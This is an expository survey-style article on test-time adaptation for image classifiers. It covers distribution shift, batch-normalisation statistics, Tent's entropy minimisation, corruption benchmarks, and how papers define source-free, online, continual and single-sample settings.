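# Settings of test-time adaptation: source-free, fully online, continual and single-sample

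## What test-time adaptation is and what defines a setting

Test-time adaptation is a family of machine-learning methods that change a trained model using the unlabelled inputs it receives after training. Practitioners usually freeze a model once it is trained, but an adaptation method keeps adjusting something, most often a small part of the model's weights, while the model is in use. The idea is older than deep learning. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, trace it to a 1998 system that fitted a speech recogniser to a new speaker from unlabelled speech. Research in its present form dates from about 2020 and has dealt mostly with image classifiers.

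The setting of a test-time adaptation method defines what the method may use and when it must make predictions. Settings vary widely between papers. In some, the method can make ten passes over the whole test set before its predictions are scored. In others, it must make a prediction for each image as it arrives and then delete the image.

### Shift, source and target

Models need adaptation because of distribution shift. A model is trained on labelled source data with joint distribution $p_S(x,y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$, then applied to unlabelled target data with distribution $p_T(x,y)$. If the two distributions differ, accuracy usually falls.

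The source and target distributions can differ in several ways. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking input to label does not, so $p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$ but $p_S(y|x) = p_T(y|x)$. For example, fog changes how a dog looks in a photograph but not its correct label. In label shift, the class frequencies change but each class looks the same, so $p_S(y) \neq p_T(y)$ but $p_S(x|y) = p_T(x|y)$. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, give medical screening and fraud detection as examples, since the share of positive cases there changes over time. Real shifts often combine the two. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, add concept shift, where the same inputs receive different labels (for instance, from annotators with other habits), and conditional shift, where the appearance of each class changes but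 the class frequencies do not. They find that the large majority of methods address only covariate shift.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) argue in *TENT* that a deployed model has to keep making predictions before anyone can collect and label target data to retrain it. The source data may also be unavailable, because whoever distributes the model withholds them for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit. Adaptation can then use only the model, the target inputs and the model's outputs on them.

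### Batch normalisation, entropy and pseudo-labels

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers. Such a layer treats each channel of features (one of the parallel feature maps inside the network) separately and computes

$$\hat{x} = \gamma \cdot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant for numerical stability. During training, the layer computes the mean and variance from the current batch. It also keeps a running average of each. After batch $k$, it updates the average for the mean by $\mu_S \leftarrow (1-\rho)\mu_S + \rho\hat{\mu}_k$, where $\hat{\mu}_k$ is the batch's mean and $\rho$ sets how fast the average moves. It updates the average for the variance the same way. After training, the layer uses these saved averages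 to normalize every input.

For example, suppose a channel has a saved mean of 4 and a saved standard deviation of 2, with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$. An activation of 6 is normalised to 1. If haze halves every activation in the channel, the 6 becomes a 3 and the layer outputs −0.5, a value that represented something else to the next layer in training. Using the mean and standard deviation of the hazy images (2 and 1) would restore the output to 1. More generally, if a shift turns every $x$ into $ax+b$ with $a>0$, the mean becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so the normalised value does not change, leaving $\epsilon$ aside. This is the main reason to replace the saved statistics. The drawback is that a batch's mean also depends on which classes the batch contains, so the formula adjusts for a surplus of dogs in the same way as it adjusts for haze.

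Prediction entropy measures how undecided a classifier's output is. For class probabilities $p_c$, it is $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. With two classes and natural logarithms, an output of (0.5, 0.5) has entropy 0.69, (0.9, 0.1) has 0.33 and (0.99, 0.01) has 0.06. The formula uses no labels, so a method can lower entropy on unlabeled target data. However, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same entropy, so low entropy does not show that a prediction is correct.

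Minimising entropy pushes a prediction further towards whichever class already leads. With two classes, let $z=\log(p/(1-p))$ be the score behind the probability $p$. The entropy $H$ then has gradient $dH/dz = -z\,p(1-p)$, so a descent step raises a positive score and lowers a negative one. If each prediction could be adjusted separately, lowering entropy would make the answers more confident without ever changing them. Wang and Shelhamer's group guard against this trivial solution by optimising over a whole batch at once, using parameters that all its inputs share. An adjustment driven by the clear cases then also moves the doubtful ones, sometimes across the decision boundary.

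A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction used as if it were the true label. In Liang and colleagues' general form, pseudo-labelling minimises the average of $w(x)\cdot d(\hat{y}, p(y|x;\theta))$, where $\hat{y}$ is the pseudo-label, $d$ is a divergence such as cross-entropy and $w(x)$ is a weight for the input. Often the weight is 1 if the model's highest predicted probability passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.8, an output of (0.9, 0.1) gets the first class as its label and contributes a cross-entropy loss of $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$, while (0.6, 0.4) contributes nothing. Confident mistakes also pass the threshold, and training then reinforces them.

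### Test-time normalisation and Tent

Test-time normalisation replaces the saved statistics with statistics of the test inputs and leaves every learned weight unchanged. It is used in more than one setting. AdaBN, an early version, computes the new statistics over the entire target set, whereas PredBN recomputes them for each test batch.

Tent, short for test entropy, adds a learning step. It proceeds as follows.

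1. Discard the saved means and variances. Freeze all weights except the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ of the normalisation layers, which make up less than 1% of the parameters.
2. Pass batch $B_t$ through the network, normalising at each layer with the batch's own mean and variance, and output the predictions.
3. Compute the entropy of those predictions and its gradient with respect to every $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
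4. Take one gradient step, $\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\partial H/\partial\gamma$ and likewise for $\beta$, with learning rate $\eta$. Move on to $B_{t+1}$.

Steps 3 and 4 come after the model outputs its predictions, so by default the gradient step on a batch helps only the next batch. Only the new statistics affect the current batch's predictions. For a batch to benefit from its own gradient step, it must go through the network a second time, which takes more computation.

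Because of this timing, the first batch of any stream receives only test-time normalisation. If an operator restored the original weights after every batch, the default form of Tent would reduce to plain test-time normalisation on every batch, because each gradient step would be undone before it could affect a prediction. The four lines of the algorithm therefore describe two different methods, depending on a resetting rule that they don't state.

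Restricting the updates to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ also matters, because when Wang and Shelhamer's group let the entropy gradient change all the weights, the result never improved on the unadapted model. Even the restricted version needs extra memory, since computing the gradient requires the network's intermediate activations. On ViT-Base, an image transformer, Niu and colleagues cite 5,165 MB for Tent against 832 MB for inference alone. Transformers of this kind also lack batch-normalisation layers, so they have no batch statistics to replace.

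### The corruption benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from three sets of corrupted images, CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made them in 2019 from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. The standard protocol applies 15 types of corruption, such as Gaussian noise and defocus blur, at five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted copies of each set. Researchers use the labels only to score the predictions.

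Papers use "mean error" for two different averages: the mean over the 15 corruption types at the worst severity, $\frac{1}{15}\sum_c E_{c,5}$, or the mean over all 75 combinations of type and severity, $\frac{1}{75}\sum_{c,s} E_{c,s}$, where $E_{c,s}$ is the share of wrong predictions under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The list of corruptions also varies. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) counts 19 types in CIFAR-10-C, which gives 950,000 images instead of the 750,000 in the 15-type protocol.

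The original Tent experiments gave these errors on the CIFAR sets, at the worst severity:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| Test-time normalisation | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Pseudo-labels with a tuned threshold | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |

Most of Tent's gain comes from the normalisation statistics. Normalisation alone accounts for 23.5 of the 26.5 percentage points by which Tent reduces error on CIFAR-10-C, and for 24.6 of the 29.9 on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, averaged over severities, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for normalisation alone.

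Entropy is a less certain substitute for the missing labels than the table might suggest. Across the 75 corrupted copies of CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.22 between the change in entropy and the change in the true loss. Other researchers built the test sets CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 by repeating the original collection procedure. Error on both is higher than on the original sets, but Tent, which rescales channels and so is well suited to corruption, did not reduce it.

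Later work has added safeguards, such as filters that drop unreliable inputs before the gradient step. Niu's group concluded in 2026 that entropy objectives suit modest covariate shifts and a reasonably well-calibrated model. The group also concluded that, under severe shifts or changes in class frequency, these objectives can reinforce confident mistakes or cause collapse, where the adapted model does worse than the original.

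Every corrupted copy in these benchmarks contains the same photographs, so class frequencies never change. But the benchmarks don't specify the order in which images arrive, how often a method may look at them, or whether the weights are reset between corruptions. In the Tent experiments, the images were shuffled, and adaptation was offline for the CIFAR figures above (first update the model, then predict) and online for ImageNet-C. "Tent's error on the corruption benchmarks" is therefore ambiguous unless the setting is also given.

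### Five questions that fix a setting

To pin a setting down, one has to answer five questions.

1. What does the method keep from the source? The range runs from the labelled data themselves, through saved statistics or a self-supervised task built into the original training, to the bare weights.
2. How many passes may it make over the target data? Offline adaptation has all target inputs available, often for several passes, before it gives final predictions. Online adaptation takes inputs in order, and no prediction may depend on an input that comes later.
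3. How many inputs does each step use? A step may draw on the whole set, a batch of 64 or 128, or one image.
4. In what order do the inputs arrive? They may come shuffled from one steady distribution, or from a changing one, with or without a signal at each change. Neighbouring inputs may share a class, as video frames do.
5. What happens to the weights afterwards? In episodic adaptation they return to their source values after each input or batch. Persistent weights carry earlier changes into later predictions. Some protocols reset at the boundary between two distributions, which requires that somebody knows where the boundary is.

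A single-image method need not reset after each image, and a changing stream does not require persistent weights. Niu and colleagues distinguish the data used for an update from how long the update lasts. A method can learn from one observation and keep the result for the rest of the stream. Their example of the reverse is Tent, which updates batch by batch, while the protocol determines whether its state is kept.

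The answers to the second and fifth questions determine which inputs a prediction may depend on. Let $B_1,\dots,B_m$ be the target batches, $\theta_0$ the source weights and $S$ anything else kept from the source. The prediction on $B_t$ may then use:

- in episodic adaptation, $\theta_0$, $S$ and $B_t$;
- in online adaptation with persistent weights, $\theta_0$, $S$ and $B_1,\dots,B_t$;
- in offline adaptation, $\theta_0$, $S$ and $B_1,\dots,B_m$.

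Each line contains the one before it, so a method that obeys the episodic rule is also allowed under the online rule, and an online method is allowed under the offline rule. The reverse isn't true, so an offline result doesn't show how the same procedure would score if it had to answer as the data came in. A larger set of permitted inputs doesn't necessarily improve results, because it also gives a method more chances to learn from a wrong prediction and retain the error.

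### What the literature calls each setting

Published comparisons cover only some of these questions. For example, *Reshaping the Online Data Buffering and Organizing Mechanism for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) sorts settings by source data, target data, steady or changing distribution, and single or multiple passes, but not by batch size or resetting. The table lists the answers to all five questions for each commonly named setting.

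| Name | Kept from source | Passes | Inputs per step | Order | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | Weights and a self-supervised task prepared in training | One | One or a batch | Steady | Reset after each input; kept in the online variant |
| Fully test-time adaptation | Weights only, training unaltered | One or several | A batch in Tent | Open; shuffled in Tent's tests | Open |
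| Test-time domain adaptation (Liang and colleagues) | Weights, no source data | Usually several | Batches, with the whole set available | Steady | One final model for all predictions |
| Test-time batch adaptation (Liang and colleagues) | Weights, sometimes a prepared task | Current batch only | One or more | No effect across batches | Reset after each batch |
| Online test-time adaptation (Liang and colleagues) | Weights | One | One or more | Steady or changing | Kept |
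| Online test-time adaptation (Wang and colleagues, 2023 survey) | Weights, training unaltered | One | A batch | One distribution at a time | Reset after each distribution |
| Continual test-time adaptation | Weights | One | Usually a batch | Changing, no signal | Kept |
| Gradual test-time adaptation | Varies | One | Usually a batch | Changing in small steps, e.g. severity 1 to 5 | Kept |

The two rows for "online" are the most troublesome. In Liang's survey, an online method keeps what it has learned from earlier batches, and continual adaptation is the case where those batches come from different distributions. In the 2023 survey by Wang and colleagues, an online method resets the model to its source weights after each distribution, and continual adaptation is a separate task. Error measured with these resets cannot include damage carried over from an earlier corruption. Tent uses the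 word even more loosely and reports "online" digit-recognition results after ten epochs, although both surveys allow an online method to see the data only once.

Researchers disagree about what counts as test-time adaptation. Liang et al. include adaptation on the complete target set as one of three branches, alongside batch and online adaptation. Xiao and Snoek require adaptation to happen along with inference. They therefore classify that branch as source-free domain adaptation, because it adds a separate stage between training and use. As a result, a claim about what "test-time adaptation methods" achieve may or may not cover the methods with the most access to data.

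"Source-free" also has two meanings. It can describe any method that keeps no source samples, but in the phrase "source-free domain adaptation" it usually means offline adaptation with several passes. Online Tent is source-free only in the first sense. Niu and colleagues use the term both ways within a few paragraphs. Other names for the offline setting include "source data-absent domain adaptation", "model adaptation" and Liang's "test-time domain adaptation".

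The term "test-time training" causes confusion between the first question and the third. Most authors use it to mean that the original training included a self-supervised task, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, and that the method keeps optimising this task on test inputs. But Liang's survey also gives "standard test-time training" as a synonym for adaptation to a single instance, which concerns how many inputs a step uses. Xiao and Snoek call this single-input case sample-wise inference.

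"Continual" is the best defined of these words, but papers still disagree about what the model is told about distribution changes. Zhu and colleagues state that the model has no information about when the distribution changes, and the 2023 survey of online methods agrees. Xiao and Snoek group many of the same methods under "dynamic inference" and write that such methods typically assume annotations of the distributions. A method that depends on those annotations solves an easier problem than the one in the table, and its name alone does not show which of the two problems it was tested on.

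## What may be kept from the source data

What a method keeps from the source data limits which losses it can minimise during training and testing. In the Tent paper, Wang and colleagues distinguish the settings by these losses. The table below follows theirs, with an added row for saved statistics. The superscripts $s$ and $t$ mark source and target, and $S$ is the saved summary of the source.

| Case | Source data needed | Training loss | Test loss |
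|---|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Labelled data, together with the target inputs | $L(x^s,y^s)+L(x^s,x^t)$ | None |
| Test-time training | Labelled data, before deployment only | $L(x^s,y^s)+L(x^s)$ | $L(x^t)$ |
| Adaptation with saved statistics | Once, to compute $S$ | None added | $L(x^t,S)$ |
| Fully test-time adaptation | None | None added | $L(x^t)$ |

In domain adaptation, the training loss has one term that keeps the classifier correct on the source data and another that makes source and target features alike. An adversarial version trains an extra classifier to tell source features from target features, then reverses that classifier's gradients so that the network learns features the extra classifier cannot tell apart. This training happens before the model is used, so there is no test loss. When statistics of the source features are saved, the test loss usually measures how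 far the target features have moved from them.

Even when the entry is "none added", the weights come from ordinary supervised training on source labels. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) shows this in a column it adds for the pretraining loss, which is $L(x^s,y^s)$ for fully test-time adaptation. It also adds a case in which pretraining used only unlabelled images from outside the source domain, so the weights contain no information from labelled source data.

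### Test-time training

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, prepare a model for adaptation by also training it on a second task that needs no human labels. They rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to predict the rotation. Because the program chooses the rotation, the correct answer is available for any image, including a test image.

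The network has the shape of a Y. Its lower layers, with weights $\theta_e$, extract features for both tasks. Above them one branch, $\theta_m$, names the object, and the other, $\theta_s$, names the rotation. Training on $n$ source images minimises the two losses together:

$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,l_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_m,\theta_e)+l_s(x_i;\theta_s,\theta_e)\Big]$$

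When a test image arrives, the method makes a batch of randomly cropped and flipped copies of it and takes ten gradient steps on the rotation loss $l_s$ alone, changing the shared weights $\theta_e$. It then classifies the image with the new $\theta_e$ and the unchanged $\theta_m$. So, unlike in Tent's default form, the update from an image affects the prediction for that same image. The standard version then discards the new weights, while an online version keeps them for the next image.

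Why should practice at rotations help with naming objects? For a small step of size $\eta$ on the rotation loss, the main loss changes by roughly

$$l_m(\theta-\eta\nabla l_s)-l_m(\theta)\approx-\eta\,\langle\nabla l_m,\nabla l_s\rangle$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their inner product is positive and the main loss falls. Sun and colleagues prove this for smooth convex losses with a small enough step. Because deep networks are not convex, Sun and colleagues also measured the correlation between the inner product and the improvement in error over the 75 corrupted copies of CIFAR-10. It was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online one. An operator cannot run the same check after deployment because $\nabla l_m$ depends on the true label.

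The condition can fail for ordinary reasons. On video frames scaled down to CIFAR size, the update raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% and on ships from 66.7% to 77.8%, but left aeroplanes at 70.2%. Many of the aeroplane frames had black margins on two sides, which reveal the rotation. Others showed a plane against open sky, where even a person may not be able to tell which way is up.

The method requires retraining the model before adapting it. If the rotation branch does not already work on the shared features, its gradient carries no useful information about them. Retraining requires the labelled source data and control over training, so an operator who has only a finished classifier cannot use the method. After retraining, the data can be deleted. Niu and colleagues' 2026 survey therefore separates test-time training from "source-dependent" methods, which need the labelled data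 during deployment.

Retraining can also lower the error before any adaptation. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10 on which Tent gave no improvement, the ordinary model had an error of 17.4%, the jointly trained model had 16.7% with its weights fixed, and test-time training had 15.9%. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from learning the second task during training, so comparing test-time training only with the ordinary model overstates the effect of adaptation.

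### Hard cases for the word "source-free"

A method meets the loose definition of source-free if it uses no source samples while it adapts. The strict definition also excludes statistics saved from those samples. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) uses a strict definition, in which only the source model's parameters are available at deployment. Several common practices meet only the loose definition or neither.

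Class means are the plainest disagreement. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) describes a method that runs the labelled source data through the trained feature extractor $g$ once and keeps one average per class,

$$P_c=\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{i\in I_c} g(x_i^s),$$

where $I_c$ is the set of source examples with label $c$. The source samples stay out of reach from then on. The method in *Does Source-Free Time-Series Adaptation Really Require Updating the Encoder?* (2026) keeps a similar bank of class averages and has "source-free" in its name. The loose reading admits both methods and the strict reading neither. Class covariances, which record how the features of each class spread around the mean, get the same verdict.

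*Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues against needing the source data "at any stage of the pipeline" and takes its class references from the classifier's final layer instead. That layer has one row of weights per class, and an input scores highly for a class when its features point along that row. A row can therefore stand in for a class mean, though it is trained to separate classes and need not equal the mean. Both readings allow the use of these rows because they are part of the model.

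Batch normalisation makes the strict reading look somewhat arbitrary. The running means and variances in those layers are statistics of the source features, but they come with the weights and nobody counts them as saved source data. *Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Fang, Yap and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods that use these statistics to give target images the style of the source, although the statistics preserve little of what the source images depicted. The strict reading would bar the same numbers if an engineer stored them in a separate file for a network without such layers, so it really depends on whether the numbers come with an ordinary trained model.

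The EATA method is harder to place. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, combine two things: a filter that applies Tent's entropy loss only to confident and varied inputs, and a penalty for moving weights that matter on ordinary, uncorrupted images. The penalty is

$$R=\sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{o})^2,\qquad \omega_i=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i^{o}}L_{CE}\big(f_{\theta^{o}}(x_q),\hat y_q\big)\right)^2$$

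Here $\theta^{o}$ are the source weights, $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\hat y_q$ is the source model's own prediction on $x_q$. A weight has a large $\omega_i$ if a small change in it would disturb these predictions, and the penalty then holds it near its source value. The $Q$ inputs are unlabelled samples from the source distribution, 2,000 in the main experiments. According to the paper, 500 are enough for ImageNet-C and results are stable from 300 upwards. The $\omega_i$ are computed once, before adaptation begins.

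Papers differ on whether EATA uses source data. The 2022 EATA paper marks source data as absent in its table of settings. The samples EATA keeps are test images rather than training images, and the paper suggests collecting them from the incoming stream with a detector for unusual inputs. The 2026 survey, which has the same first author, files EATA under "source-light" methods, and *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers* lists it among methods that use source data partially. Under the loose reading, EATA counts as source-free because it uses no training samples during adaptation. Under the strict reading, the answer depends on where the samples come from. Samples from the deployment stream are target data that happen to look like the source, while samples from a set that the model's developer held back amount to a saved summary of the source. An operator whose camera has only ever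 delivered foggy images has no clean ones to collect and would need the developer's.

The paper also gives results without the penalty. Averaged over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at the worst severity, with a reset after each, error was 57.4% for Tent, 51.9% for the filter alone and 52.2% for the filter with the penalty. The improvement over Tent on corrupted images therefore requires no clean samples and holds under the strict reading. The penalty, which does require them, kept accuracy on clean images close to its original level after adaptation.

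Either reading allows a stored copy of the source weights, such as $\theta^{o}$ in the penalty, because it contains no information beyond what the operator received. Any method that resets the weights also needs such a copy. EATA's copy covers only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers, and the penalty as a whole took 9.8 MB of extra memory on ResNet-50.

A source-free method can still depend on how the source model was trained. SHOT (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2020, *Source Data-absent Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Hypothesis Transfer and Labeling Transfer*) freezes the source classifier and retrains the feature extractor on target inputs alone. But its source model is trained with label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the correct class from 1 to a slightly smaller value (0.91 with ten classes and the paper's setting) and spreads the rest over the other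 classes. This tightens the class clusters, which helps adaptation. SHOT is source-free on both readings but falls outside fully test-time adaptation as the Tent paper defines it, because it prepares the source model for adaptation. Label smoothing is a much smaller change to training than adding a rotation branch, and many models are already trained with it.

Labelled data can also enter through the choice of settings. EATA drops any input whose entropy exceeds $0.4\ln C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. Niu and colleagues chose 0.4 after comparing the accuracy of eight values on ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise, which requires labels for the corrupted images. They then kept 0.4 for their other experiments, which limits the effect of this tuning. Their second threshold, on how similar an input's prediction may be to earlier ones, is 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. Both readings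 of "source-free" allow this use of labels, since the labels belong to the target data. But an operator without labels could not choose settings this way, so the reported error may be lower than the operator would get.

### Privacy, storage and third-party models

Researchers usually give privacy as the first reason for barring the source data. Liang, Hu and colleagues mention personal phones, hospital records and the European Union's data protection regulation. Keeping the records off the deployed device prevents one obvious kind of exposure, in which someone copies them from the device.

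A model can reveal information about its source data even when that data is withheld. According to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025), a large body of research shows that models can memorise and leak training samples, often the unusual ones. An attacker can also test whether a particular record was in the training set. *Source Models Leak What They Shouldn't* (2026) reports experiments in which models still recognised classes found only in the source data after source-free adaptation. The paper proposes making the model unlearn those classes during adaptation.

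If the weights already reveal this much, privacy is a weaker reason not to keep class means as well. An average over a thousand patients reveals little about any one of them. Small classes are the exception, because the mean of a class with one member is that member's feature vector. A privacy rule that sets a minimum class size or adds noise to the means therefore seems more sensible than a ban on all statistics.

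Limited storage is a clear reason not to keep the source images, but a poor reason not to keep summaries of their features. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features in its last layer, the means for all 1,000 classes take about 8 MB at four bytes per number, and one covariance matrix shared by all classes takes about 17 MB. A full covariance matrix for every class would take about 17 GB in total, so storage begins to matter for more detailed summaries.

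Keeping a saved mean instead of the source data reduces computation as well as storage. Wang and colleagues adapted a digit classifier from SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed in the street, to the handwritten digits of MNIST. The source set was about seven times the size of the target set. The methods that trained on both sets ran for ten epochs and Tent ran for one, so Tent needed about one-eightieth of the computation. Aligning to a saved mean requires no pass over the source data, so it also avoids nearly all the computation of training on both sets.

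The best argument for the strict reading is that many operators did not train the model they use. A developer who publishes weights seldom publishes class means too, and the operator cannot compute them afterwards without the data. The 2026 survey by Niu and colleagues makes this point about third-party models. Some operators cannot even access the parameters and can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Fang and colleagues call this black-box adaptation, as distinct from white-box adaptation, where the parameters are accessible. Tent needs gradients, so it cannot be used in the black-box case. The strict reading therefore describes a common situation, but a company that adapts its own model has no reason to accept it.

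### What the comparisons say about the value of source data

The Tent paper tested methods from three of the four cases on the same corrupted images. All the methods adapted offline, and the figures are error rates at the highest corruption severity.

| Method | Uses source data | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Ordinary training only | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial domain adaptation | While adapting | 18.3% | 38.9% |
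| Self-supervised domain adaptation (UDA-SS) | While adapting | 16.7% | 47.0% |
| Test-time training | In joint training | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| Tent | Ordinary training only | 14.3% | 37.3% |

Tent had the lowest error with the least access, so a method can do well on image corruptions without source data. Source data may still help, and the best achievable error with them cannot be higher than the best without, since anyone who has the data can ignore them and run Tent. The table compares only particular methods, and the differences between them are large. On CIFAR-100-C, the two methods that trained on source data were 8.1 points apart, while the better of them was within 1.6 points of Tent.

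The rankings also differ between papers. In the table, UDA-SS, which learns rotation and position tasks on source and target images together, does slightly better than test-time training on CIFAR-10-C. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, online test-time training had the lower error on 13 of the 15 corruptions, with a mean error of 20.4% against 22.6% for UDA-SS. Their network used group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, whereas the Tent paper's networks used batch normalisation. Sun and colleagues explain their result by arguing that UDA-SS has to find features that suit both distributions, while test-time training is allowed to forget the source.

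The ranking of test-time training and Tent also varies between experiments. In the EATA experiments on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all severities, test-time training had an error of 15.6% and Tent 20.2%. But test-time training started from a jointly trained model with an error of 22.8%, while Tent started from an ordinary model with an error of 28.4%. Test-time training also used 32 backward passes per image, while Tent used one. Because the methods differ in so many ways besides source access, none of these rankings isolates its effect.

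Shifts between digit datasets are more informative, because the source data sometimes make a very large difference. In the table below, MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds, and USPS is another set of handwritten digits.

| Shift | No adaptation | UDA-SS | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN to MNIST | 18.2% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| SVHN to USPS | 19.3% | 18.4% | 16.3% |
| SVHN to MNIST-M | 39.7% | 22.2% | 37.0% |
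| MNIST to SVHN | 71.3% | 38.7% | 79.8% |

In the last row, a model trained only on plain handwritten digits has to classify house numbers in colour photographs. Tent did worse than no adaptation, while UDA-SS nearly halved the error. Tent's entropy minimisation probably reinforced the model's leading predictions, which were wrong seven times in ten here. UDA-SS keeps training on correctly labelled source digits, so the supervised loss would rise if the features drifted so far that a 3 was classified as an 8.

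But a high starting error cannot be the whole explanation. On VisDA-C, where the source images are computer renderings and the target images are real photographs, Tent reduced the unadapted model's error from 56.1% to 45.6%. Nobody can tell from the starting error alone whether minimizing entropy will help or harm, and an operator without labels doesn't know the starting error anyway.

Wang and colleagues concluded that success on MNIST to SVHN "presently requires joint optimization over source and target". The experiment supports a narrower claim, because UDA-SS had two self-supervised tasks and more optimisation as well as the labelled source data. The paper also gives no result on this shift for test-time training or saved class means, either of which might have recovered much of the difference. It quotes 45.5% for DIRT-T, another domain-adaptation method, but DIRT-T used a different architecture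 and tuned its settings on labelled target data, so that figure reflects access to target labels as well as source data.

### How much a saved summary recovers

Saved statistics would be a good compromise if a few megabytes of them gave most of the benefit of the source data, and there is some support for this on image classifiers. TTAC matches target features to stored source means and covariances. In 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10-C, removing these statistics raised its error from 10.94% to 13.74%, so they helped noticeably, though the method still worked without them.

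The benefit does not carry over to every kind of model. Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, tried the same idea on three models that answer questions about images. Such a model cuts the image into patches, turns each into a vector called a visual token, and passes the whole sequence to a language model. The researchers saved the mean and standard deviation of each feature on clean images, estimated the same two numbers from the corrupted stream, and corrected every activation by

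$$T(x)=\mu_{\text{src}}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{src}}}{\sigma_{\text{tgt}}}\,(x-\mu_{\text{tgt}})$$

Corruption lowered the three models' accuracy by 8.1, 12.3 and 10.4 percentage points. The better version of the correction, which adjusts each layer by how far its statistics have drifted, recovered 1.0, 1.1 and 1.6 points. It recovered more than half of the loss only for reduced contrast, and only on two of the models. But when the researchers averaged the tokens into a single vector per image and trained a linear classifier on it, the same kind of correction restored most of that classifier's lost accuracy.

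More source information did not help much either. A small neural network was trained to correct corrupted tokens using pairs of clean and corrupted tokens from 500 images, which no deployed system would have. On held-out images it recovered at most a quarter of the lost accuracy, because the shifts of individual tokens point in nearly unrelated directions from one image to the next. Only averaging the tokens leaves a common direction that a fixed correction can remove. Moving each token towards its own clean value did restore accuracy, in proportion to the distance moved, but a deployed system cannot do this because the source data does not contain the clean version of a new photograph.

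## The whole test set or a single pass

A method that keeps nothing from the source may still have as much target data as it likes. What separates offline from online adaptation is whether later inputs can influence a prediction. Let $x_1,x_2,\dots$ be the target inputs in order of arrival. Adaptation is online if every prediction has the form

$$\hat y_t=F(\theta_0,S,x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where $\theta_0$ are the source weights and $S$ is anything else kept from the source. It is offline if some $\hat y_t$ can change when a later input changes. Su, Xu and Jia (2022), in *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, state the same condition in words. An engineer can test for it by running a method on two streams that agree up to time $t$ and differ afterwards. All predictions up to $t$ must be identical.

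Some applications require online adaptation. In a longer version of the paper, Su, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a surveillance camera, which has to work as soon as it is installed. An archive that needs labels for a million old photographs can wait for them, so it can adapt offline.

The condition allows a method to revisit inputs it has already received. Whether a method meets the condition also depends on what counts as one arrival. With test-time normalisation in batches of 64, the prediction for the first image depends on the other 63. If the images arrive one at a time, the system has to wait for 63 later inputs before it can make that prediction, so the method meets the condition if a batch counts as one arrival but not if each image does.

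### Predicting before or after the update

Papers use "online" for at least two procedures, and a third is easy to mistake for them. Below, $\theta_t$ denotes the weights after the update on batch $B_t$, and $B_m$ is the last batch.

| Procedure | Weights that label $B_t$ | Last batch that can affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, then update | $\theta_{t-1}$ | $B_t$, through normalisation statistics only |
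| Update, then predict | $\theta_t$ | $B_t$ |
| Delay the answer by $k$ batches | $\theta_{t+k}$ | $B_{t+k}$ |
| Offline | $\theta_m$, or later weights after more passes | $B_m$ |

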